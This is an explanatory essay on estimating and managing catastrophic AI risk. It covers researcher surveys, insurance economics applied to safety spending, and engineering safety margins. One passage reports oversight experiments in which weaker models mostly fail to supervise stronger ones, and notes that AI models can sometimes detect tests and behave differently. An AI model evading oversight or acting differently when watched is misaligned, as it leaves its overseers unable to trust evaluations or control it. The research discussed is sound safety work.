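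Grace's other main caveat is that it's unclear what the answers mean. The questions in the first two rows of the table define the outcome almost exactly as an AI catastrophe, but they combine extinction with a loss of power that humans might survive, and nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between the two. Grace suspects that little of it was for literal extinction, since some respondents wrote in other outcomes and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. "Extremely bad" is even vaguer. A respondent could reasonably apply it to something terrible but not permanent, such as a long worldwide dictatorship that eventually fell.

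Newspapers rarely kept these distinctions. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reported that when the 2023 results came out in January 2024, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. It also suggested that the survey might have been biased towards an alarmist view, but that charge looks weak given the evidence about who replied. The headlines did exaggerate, though, because the question was about extinction or something similar and they mentioned only extinction.

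### The 2023 survey and the missing results for 2024

For its October 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted around 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The claim that "half the researchers say 10%" was therefore true for the question with the highest share but overstated the results for the others, much as in 2022.

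Grace and colleagues report that 68% of the same researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents therefore expected things to go well but still saw a risk of disaster that no passenger would accept on an ordinary flight. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

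These answers are now more than three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results do not seem to have appeared, so any AI Impacts figure for extinction quoted today dates from 2023 at the latest. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. Her later defence of the method still described them as "coming soon".

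### A probability and a greatest worry

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London think it was a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that AI Impacts treated researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that a forecast of extinction hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In June and July 2024, the team asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

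O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into about fifty categories. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, the category for fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. The team calls this a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

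The 3% is a share of people, while the 5% and 10% are probabilities, so both surveys could accurately describe the same researchers. If three in a hundred airline engineers said crashes were what worried them most about flying, and the rest said noise, fuel or delays, we would learn what is on their minds but not how often planes crash. Similarly, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still answer "misinformation" when asked for their biggest worry, perhaps because it is already happening.

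The 3% figure covers only the answers that the team sorted under existential risk. Separate categories covered alignment and control (4%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, because one answer could fall into several categories. Not all of these people had a catastrophe in mind. But Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

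Grace thinks the London survey has the weaker method. Its team invited 99,516 people who had written online papers and analysed 4,260 replies, which is 4.3%. The team's own figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. They offered no payment, and they accept that people who like answering such questions probably don't represent the whole field. Critics wrongly attributed a "4% response rate" to AI Impacts, but that is close to the true rate for the London survey, the one most often cited against AI Impacts. It is therefore hard to reject one survey for self-selection and rely on the other, although the London finding that worries are diverse would hold even with a good deal of bias.

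In the London survey, some 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

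Just over half of the London team's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The team left the term undefined, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Respondents who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

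### Newer estimates and different disasters

Respondents to more recent surveys have again given probabilities, but for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

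This survey counts something as a catastrophe if AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked for its probability under two assumptions about the period up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median experts answered:

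| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The bottom right-hand figure resembles the one in ten from the plane comparison. Someone could now truthfully say that half of a panel of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but they would have to add that this is the chance by 2100 if progress is rapid, and that catastrophe here means the death of a tenth of humanity. That would be worse than any war or epidemic of the past century, but the survivors could in principle rebuild. The definition also excludes a permanent loss of human power in which few people die, which AI Impacts included.

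Each column assumes a particular pace of progress, so an overall probability also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get 6% by 2100. The gap between the columns may be more informative than either figure, since the median expert considers a catastrophe about five times as likely if progress is rapid. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity had died.

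The panel's answers also give some idea of how unusual Evan Hubinger's estimate is. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years at more than 10%. Killing everyone would easily meet the panel's definition, so his probability for the panel's event must be at least as high. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave that event a 5% chance by 2050. That is less than half of Hubinger's figure, although the panel was asked about a less severe outcome over a longer period.

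Most of the experts expect serious trouble short of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause a single event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who have the best record of prediction, were the most worried group on this question, at 70%. The public said 35%.

People who work on preventing such disasters give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest was 5%, which was also the median for machine-learning researchers in 2022, and the highest was 95%.

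The 25% figure is not a p(doom) for AI, because the question didn't mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. The respondents were also there because they already considered these dangers important. Their answers show what committed specialists believe, and the organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards concern. A newspaper that reported that "AI experts" see a one-in-four chance of doom would repeat the op-ed's mistake on a larger scale.

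### Asking about the decision itself

All these surveys cover how dangerous AI is or what people fear, but not what to do about it. The plane comparison is about a decision, and in some surveys researchers were asked about that decision directly. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. A researcher could hold that preference without wanting anyone to stop.

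*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. If that holds for the field as a whole, it supports the last step of the plane argument more directly than any estimate of extinction risk does, because these researchers have presumably given some weight to the downsides of delay.

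"Slowing or stopping" combines two policies that people in the debate treat separately. Dario Amodei and Jacob Coxon disagree about which of the two is needed, yet both could count towards the same majority. Wanting a slower pace also does not imply a high p(doom). A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million might still want to slow down to protect people's jobs or to give companies time to fix security flaws.

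## Household insurance as a model for spending on AI safety

A household that worries about fire can choose how much to spend on protection, while an airline passenger can only board or stay behind. People who compare AI safety with insurance are therefore usually asking for spending on safety rather than a ban on AI development.

### Why fire insurance is worth its price

Insurers have to pay their staff out of premiums, so they charge more than they expect to pay out in claims, and the average customer loses money. If a $300,000 house has a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year, the expected loss is $300 a year. A household that pays $400 a year to insure it is $100 a year worse off on average.

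It can still be right to buy the policy, because a dollar matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to well-being. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then as great an improvement as going from $200,000 to $400,000. A fire would leave this household with $100,000, which is two halvings. The most it would pay for full cover follows from the guaranteed wealth that it would find exactly as good as the gamble:

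400,000^0.999 × 100,000^0.001 ≈ $399,446

So the household would pay up to $554 a year to remove the risk, almost twice its expected loss. At a price of $400, both the household and the insurer gain.

Nearly all of the extra $254 comes from the size of the loss. If the same household had a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a $3,000 laptop, its expected loss would be $3, and it would pay only about a cent more than that for insurance. This is why it makes sense to insure a house but not a laptop, and why advocates of AI safety think the reasoning applies especially to the largest possible loss.

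The formula can't be extended that far, however. Under logarithmic utility, having nothing at all is infinitely bad, so a household would pay almost everything it owned to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of total ruin, which nobody does. Even for ordinary losses, prudent people don't buy all the safety they can get. Loubergé and Dionne (2024), in *Developments in Risk and Insurance Economics*, recount Kenneth Arrow's 1963 proof that when an insurer charges the expected loss plus a fixed percentage, a risk-averse customer does best to accept a deductible and bear part of the loss. Household insurance therefore supports spending something on AI safety, but it is a poor argument for spending until no risk remains.

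### Three kinds of protection

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker compared insurance with other ways of dealing with a risk. Their terms are still standard:

| Kind of protection | What the money does | For a house | For AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market insurance | Buys compensation if the loss occurs | A fire policy | A liability policy for an AI company |
| Self-protection | Makes the loss less likely | Rewiring | Research on keeping AI under control |
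| Self-insurance | Makes the loss smaller if it occurs | A sprinkler system | Paper records that keep a hospital open during a cyberattack |

AI safety research is mostly self-protection. Researchers study alignment, test models for dangerous abilities and monitor them in use to make a catastrophe less likely. Self-insurance, which limits the damage if a catastrophe happens, is useful against smaller disasters, but it could help against an extinction threat only by keeping some people alive, for example a few thousand in a shelter.

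Market insurance can't help with extinction. A policy moves money from the years when nothing goes wrong to the year of the fire, when the family needs it most, but extinction would leave no one to receive the payout. Levine (2025) writes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that there would be no humans left to sue, "so nobody will pay for that."

The $554 is relevant to AI even though it is the price of getting $300,000 back, because the household would pay the same amount to remove all risk of fire by rewiring. In both cases it ends up with a guaranteed sum. If rewiring only halved the risk, the household would pay up to about $277 a year to reduce its expected loss by $150. For a rare loss like this one, the reasoning behind insurance also applies quite well to prevention.

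Something may be worth protecting even if people don't insure it. Cook and Graham (1977) found in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* that a rational person will typically not fully insure irreplaceable things, such as good health or the life of a child, even at a fair price. Parents have no financial reason to insure a small child's life, since the child earns nothing and the money would not bring the child back. Yet they might spend all they have to keep the child safe. The amount for which people would insure something irreplaceable therefore understates what protecting it is worth to them.

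Cook and Graham also repeat an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a town without fire insurance pays $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year. If the residents could pool their losses, the engine would be worth only $10,000 a year to them. Similarly, if nobody will insure a country against an AI disaster that leaves survivors much poorer, preventing that disaster is worth more than the expected damage.

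### Do risk-averse people spend more on prevention?

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that more cautious people should spend more on reducing the damage a disaster would do (self-insurance), but not always more on making it less likely (self-protection). Their note was published in a journal in 1985 and became one of the most cited papers on the subject.

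*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives an example of how this can happen. Someone has $200 and a 65% chance of losing $100. For $30, they can reduce that chance to 35%. Their expected loss would fall from $65 to $35, a reduction equal to the cost, so a risk-neutral person would be indifferent. A risk-averse person with logarithmic utility would turn the offer down, because they would pay no more than about $27.

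The reason is that the $30 is gone whatever happens. The worst outcome is $100 without the precaution and $70 with it, and the $70 outcome still has a 35% chance. Insurance would have paid out in that case, but a precaution that fails leaves its buyer with even less money after a loss. McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991) point out in *Paying to Improve Your Chances* that someone who spends more in this way is in one sense taking a greater risk.

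They also found that risk-averse people spend more than people without risk aversion to reduce a small chance of disaster, which is like buying insurance, and less to obtain a small chance of a good outcome, which is more like gambling. The household with the $300,000 house would pay about $4,300 to cut its risk of fire from 10% to 9%, but only about $2,200 to cut it from 50% to 49%. Someone without risk aversion would pay $3,000 in both cases. The household would pay less than that once its risk of fire is above about 28%, a threshold that varies with the people and the amounts involved.

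This somewhat weakens the argument that risk-averse people should spend more on AI safety. The argument holds for someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely and expects to survive it but be poorer. It can fail for someone who thinks disaster is more likely than not, which is a problem because the people with the highest p(doom) are often the most eager to spend. The argument is also less reliable when the precaution might not work, as is true of alignment research. Peter describes research in which that possibility makes the effect of risk aversion even harder to predict.

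Dionne and Eeckhoudt's result depends on the wasted $30 hurting most after the loss, which doesn't apply to extinction because no one survives to miss the money. Risk-averse people therefore lose that reason to spend less on safety. They also lose their special reason to spend more, since extinction leaves no survivors who are poorer. How much to spend then depends mainly on how much people value staying alive compared with the other things they could buy.

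### Charles Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, tries to work out an amount on that basis. The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies put at about $10 million. This figure adds up what people pay for small improvements in safety, and is not the amount anyone would accept to be killed. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

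At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum is less absurd than it sounds, because it protects perhaps 40 years of life and people can spread the payments. Over 20 years, they would come to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person.

Jones compares this with the Covid pandemic. The disease had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they cut back on work, travel and shopping. Many experts put the danger from AI over the next decade at 0.3% or more, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, and concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The model also has to account for uncertainty about what the spending would achieve. People who stayed at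 home could be fairly sure of lowering their chance of infection, but nobody knows how much the same money spent on AI safety research would reduce the danger.

#### How the model works

In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of years, at the end of which everyone either dies or lives on. The best division satisfies a simple equation:

(share spent on safety) ÷ (share consumed) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

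Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more. Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by a hundredth of 1%, the risk is 1%, and the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Even these figures would justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

The full calculation needs more assumptions. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

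| Assumptions | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
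| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the main case, Americans would give up almost a sixth of their income for ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This spending follows from valuing each life at $10 million, because a cut of a third of a percentage point is about one chance in 300 of saving everybody. Most people would probably find the price shocking for such a small reduction.

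In the rows on effectiveness, the best budget first rises and then falls as safety research gets better, because poor research isn't worth much money and very good research doesn't need as much.

#### When the answer is zero

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, letting the risk vary from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, zero in 33%, and somewhere in between in fewer than 2%. On these assumptions, safety spending almost always works either well enough to justify a large amount or too poorly to justify any.

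The two groups differ in whether the first dollar is worth spending. Starting from the main case, Jones's optimal spending falls to zero if money can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, if the spending is a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1%. The surveys of researchers and forecasters give some guidance on the initial risk but none on the other two values, which Jones assumed rather than estimated from data. The 8.1% is an average over what Jones considered possible, and a reader more pessimistic about safety research can get a much lower figure from the same equations.

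Households buy insurance because they are risk-averse, but risk aversion does not raise spending in Jones's model. With the value of life held at $10 million, a person with no risk aversion would spend 20.8% of GDP in the main case, and one twice as risk-averse as Jones assumes would spend 12.9%. The more risk-averse person spends less because each further cut in consumption hurts them more. Jones's case for spending is therefore closer to the case for a crash barrier, which a highway department builds if it saves enough lives for its cost, than to a strict insurance argument.

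Actual spending is far below any of the positive results. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column from 2025, puts 1% of US GDP at about $300 billion. It cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024, which is about 0.03% of that $300 billion. The gap is so wide that the exact optimum hardly matters for the next decision, which depends on whether another billion dollars would do any good. The first billions may well do more than the last, since researchers can start with the most promising work. Jones doesn't explain what $300 billion would pay for, and a field that spends $100 million couldn't absorb it quickly.

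Two other simplifications make the result hard to turn into policy. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, and leaves the choice between growth and safety to a separate model. Jones also assumes that a single typical person decides for everyone, which rules out countries leaving others to pay for safety.

### What an insurer needs

AI companies can also buy actual insurance, and some people hope that insurers will improve AI safety as they once improved fire safety. An insurer has to be able to pool and price losses.

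Pooling risks works when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of burning down each year. It can expect about 100 fires a year, and in about 95% of years the number will be between 80 and 120, so it can predict fairly well what it will have to pay. If all the houses stood in one dry forest, the insurer could go for decades without a claim and then face 100,000 at once. Loubergé and Dionne trace this point to Karl Borch, who showed in 1962 that people can get rid of individual risks by pooling them, but can only share a risk that strikes the whole economy. An AI catastrophe would be the extreme case, with no unaffected policyholders to pay for the rest.

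AI insurance is difficult to price because AI has no long record of claims, although insurers have managed without one before. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout adds that AI is in one way easier to price than a reactor, because testers can attack a live system cheaply to see how it fails. Trout's greater worry is that AI changes so fast that last year's losses may be a poor guide to next year's.

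*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper problem, which is that somebody has to think of an event before an insurer can estimate its probability, and people tend to imagine only disasters like those they have already seen. The paper proposes building on the US government's exercise in pricing hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one scenario from 2024, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and officials specified the street corner, the time and the wind. For AI, one team would write such scenarios and a separate team of underwriters would estimate their probability and cost. Carpenter and colleagues think this would correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since a vague fear can seem less likely once somebody has to spell out each step. The estimates would be credences rather than frequencies, but they would be about clearly described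 events.

### AI policies in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 Trout, a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), reported that some large insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies. AIUC and other start-ups, including Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, were competing to sell separate policies for those risks. Their typical customer is a young company that sells AI products to larger, more cautious businesses and wants to show that somebody will pay if the product fails.

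Some AI companies have themselves made similar promises to their customers. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recall in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Microsoft offered in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and that OpenAI, Adobe and others did the same within months. Lawyers and insurers already understand such losses, and a lawsuit against one customer doesn't bankrupt the others.

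Cover for larger losses is scarce. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough insurance even for multibillion-dollar lawsuits, which concern much smaller harms than the catastrophes experts warn about. No insurer would expressly cover an AI catastrophe. But many insurers may have been covering smaller AI disasters unintentionally, because older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout fears a repeat of what followed the attacks of September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly limited or withdrew terrorism cover, and banks would not lend without it, so major building projects stopped until the government stepped in.

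Insurers' decisions about whether to cover AI companies, and at what price, don't reveal a p(doom). An insurer that refuses to cover an AI company may think disaster is likely, or may not know how to set a price. A low premium wouldn't show that extinction is unlikely either. An insurer that promised to pay for every harm AI might cause could leave extinction out of its premium without losing money, because no one would be left to make a claim.

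### Could insurers make AI safer?

Trout and colleagues begin their case for insurers with America's first mutual fire insurer, which Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The company encouraged people to build in brick and helped to improve firefighting equipment. When electricity brought new causes of fire, insurers paid for Underwriters' Laboratories, which studied the hazards, wrote standards and certified products. In 1959 insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash ratings and lobbying for airbags contributed to the 90% fall in traffic deaths per mile over the century. Insurers did these things because they profit when they pay fewer claims. Trout and colleagues have an interest in the argument, since Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Trout was consulting for it, but that doesn't change the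 history.

The usual objection is moral hazard: people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff also doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Trout accepts that moral hazard is real and gives a worse example from cyber insurance. After a breach, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose in court but more likely to be attacked in the same way again.

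Ehrlich and Becker found that insurance can encourage customers to take precautions if doing so lowers their premium. A homeowner who gets a discount for rewiring has a reason to rewire, but one who pays the same premium either way has less reason to do so than an uninsured homeowner. Which side is right therefore depends largely on whether an insurer can tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Judging how careful customers are has become easier in cyber insurance, because insurers now scan their systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Trout argues that even without such information, premiums that rise with the scale of a company's business would discourage reckless growth.

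Trout also replies that insurance does the most good where people were taking too little care. A homeowner who builds in brick gets no reward for protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from that protection. Trout thinks AI companies also take too little care, because each bears the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefits, and because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

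This last point applies to insurers too. An insurer that has capped a policy at $1 billion loses the same amount whether the accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. In the historical successes, losses also came often enough for insurers to learn from them. Trout's best counterexample is nuclear power, where bad accidents are rare but insurers have still inspected plants and rated their safety. Serious incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, though government inspectors were also working in those plants. Trout wants AI companies to form a similar mutual and insure one another. With so few members, the mutual could spread very little risk, and Trout concedes that pooling isn't effective for catastrophes. But the mutual would have a strong reason to watch its members closely.

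Insurers could plausibly reduce the number of serious AI accidents, but this would protect against extinction only to the extent that the same precautions work against both. Checks that stop a model from breaking into computers might help with both, but a rule that only prevents copyright claims would not.

### Apocalypse insurance

Nobody can collect an insurance payout after human extinction, so in 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested paying people beforehand, which Soares called apocalypse insurance. The argument starts from a strict libertarian view, on which people may risk others' property or lives only if they can pay for the damage. A company that might kill everybody could never pay afterwards, so on this view it should pay a premium in advance, directly to the people whose lives it is risking.

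This works more like a tax on risk than what Ehrlich and Becker call market insurance, since it pays nothing after a loss. It would mainly encourage what they call self-protection, because a company that halved its risk would halve its bill.

At $10 million a life, a company that exposed every American to a 1% risk of death would owe each of them $100,000, or about $34 trillion in total. One critic took the superforecasters' probability of 0.38% by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and got a much lower estimate of about $100 billion a year for the whole industry over the rest of the century. That estimate excludes the value of the lives themselves. With the same probability and $10 million a life, the companies would owe Americans alone nearly $170 billion a year.

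Many of the objections concern the probability of extinction. An ordinary insurer that sets its prices too low goes bankrupt, so it has a strong reason to be accurate. Under this scheme, nobody would lose money by getting the probability wrong, because the error could only become apparent when everyone was dead. An official or court would have to choose a number, and libertarians in particular might worry about giving anyone the power to fine companies for harm that hasn't happened.

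A company that expects superintelligence to create vast wealth might also promise humanity an extra 1% of that wealth instead of paying the premium in cash. The promise might nominally be worth far more than the premium, but the company would carry on exactly as before. Requiring cash would close this loophole, though it could bankrupt a project with a small chance of disaster and a very large chance of doing good.

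Soares replied that he was arguing for a principle rather than a finished policy. Even people who want very little government, he said, should object when companies put everyone's lives at risk and pay nothing for it. This more modest claim holds even though the right premium is hard to set, since not knowing the right amount is a poor reason to charge nothing.

Deciding whose price should count is harder. Someone with no savings might accept a small risk of death for $100,000, while someone worth $50 million might refuse any sum. If everybody has to agree, one refusal stops the company. If a court sets the same payment for all, the company can go ahead, but some people will be paid for a risk they would never have agreed to take.

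## Engineering safety margins and limits on tolerable risk

With insurance, people choose how much safety to buy. Engineers usually have to meet a standard instead, and an airliner that doesn't meet it isn't allowed to carry passengers, however much its maker has spent. People who want such standards for AI often confuse safety factors with risk limits. A safety factor makes a structure stronger than it should ever need to be, while a risk limit sets a maximum probability of failure.

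### How a safety factor works

For airliners, the safety factor is normally 1.5. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which contains the US rules, designers multiply the limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. If the worst expected gust would push a wing up with a force of 100 tonnes, the wing has to bear 150. It must do so for at least three seconds without failing, according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*, an entry in an aviation safety encyclopedia. Under the rules for small planes in the eCFR, the online edition of the US code, the structure must not bend permanently in any harmful way at the limit load, but at the ultimate load it only has to hold.

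The spare 50% allows for things nobody can predict exactly. Metal varies from batch to batch, parts corrode, and occasionally a storm is worse than any on record. Where engineers are less sure than usual, they need a bigger margin. The eCFR requires a special factor for parts of small planes that have uncertain strength, are likely to deteriorate before their normal replacement, or vary because of how they are made or inspected.

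Nobody can calculate from a safety factor of 1.5 alone how often wings will break, since that also depends on how often gusts exceed the limit load and how much individual wings differ. Safety factors appeal for AI partly because they aren't probabilities, so two people who disagree wildly about p(doom) could still agree to leave a margin.

But a margin protects only against the kinds of failure engineers anticipate. De Havilland tested the cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, to twice its normal pressure. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal at pressures well below the one it had withstood in the test.

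### What a margin for AI would need

In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 upwards until they snapped, at 154% of the limit load. Boeing could do this because it knew how to measure the load and could break a wing in a hangar without hurting anyone. To set a similar safety margin, AI developers would also need a measurable load and a known point of failure. They can't cause a catastrophe to find that point, so they would have to infer it from tests that stop short of one.

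It isn't obvious what counts as the load on an AI system. It could be the system's ability, the length of time it works unsupervised, the number of copies running or the skill of the people trying to misuse it. A system might cope well with one of these and badly with another.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three students, is an attempt to plot something like load against failure when a weaker AI supervises a stronger one. Language models played four games in which one side tries to outwit the other. The load was the gap in ability between the two sides, measured in Elo points, the scale used for chess players. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess means that the stronger player wins about ten games out of eleven, the overseer succeeded about half the time in a debating game and less than 15% of the time in the other three.

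An engineer would recognise that kind of curve, but it describes games between existing models, and nobody knows whether it holds for a superintelligence. Unlike wings, AI models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested and behave differently.

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds that are closer to warning lines than to safety margins. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and requires safeguards before the company releases a model that has them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar rules. A company can use these thresholds to recognize when a model's abilities are becoming dangerous, but to have a margin it would also need to know how much its safeguards can withstand.

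Governments have begun to ask more of AI developers. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US Senate bill, all of which address loss of control and include obligations for developers. The EU code calls for companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for the limits of their tests and safeguards, but lets them choose the size of the margin.

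Outside reviewers doubt that the companies have adequate safety strategies to which a margin could be added. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the results of a safety index from the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark. The reviewers found that none of the eight companies had a robust strategy for controlling systems smarter than people. The institute graded nine companies the following summer, again with largely disappointing results (Future of Life Institute, 2026). It campaigns against superintelligence, so it isn't neutral, but its reviewers' main finding is consistent with Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

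### Official limits on risk

A regulator can limit risk without knowing exactly where a system breaks, but someone has to estimate the probability of failure. The most quoted limit comes from aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises manufacturers that a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. "Catastrophic" means that the failure would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the plane.

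British regulators worked out the number for Concorde in the 1960s:

1. Airliners at the time had about one severe accident in every million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents came from faults in the design of the plane's systems, so such faults should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
3. Analysing every fault to check the total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion.

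So the figure came from an accident record, a rough estimate and a convenient round number. Regulators kept it because planes designed using it and other rules turned out to be acceptably safe. The FAA warns that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals". A plane that meets them must also be designed so that no single failure, however improbable, can cause a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't count if experience indicates the failure can happen.

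The NRC (1997), which regulates American nuclear reactors, describes an objective of no more than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with 94 reactors, roughly the American number, would expect a damaged core about once a century. Core damage does not always kill people. About half the core melted in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no one died. For a large release of radioactive material, the commission proposed studying a stricter figure of one in a million reactor-years. These goals were meant to define "how safe is safe enough", but they do not replace the detailed regulations. The commission has since proposed to revise those regulations wholesale in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

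Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) bases its limits on the risk to an individual. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it says workers should normally face no more than a one in 1,000 chance of death a year. The limit is one in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for society's benefit. HSE regards a risk of one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between one in a million and the relevant limit is tolerable only if those responsible reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

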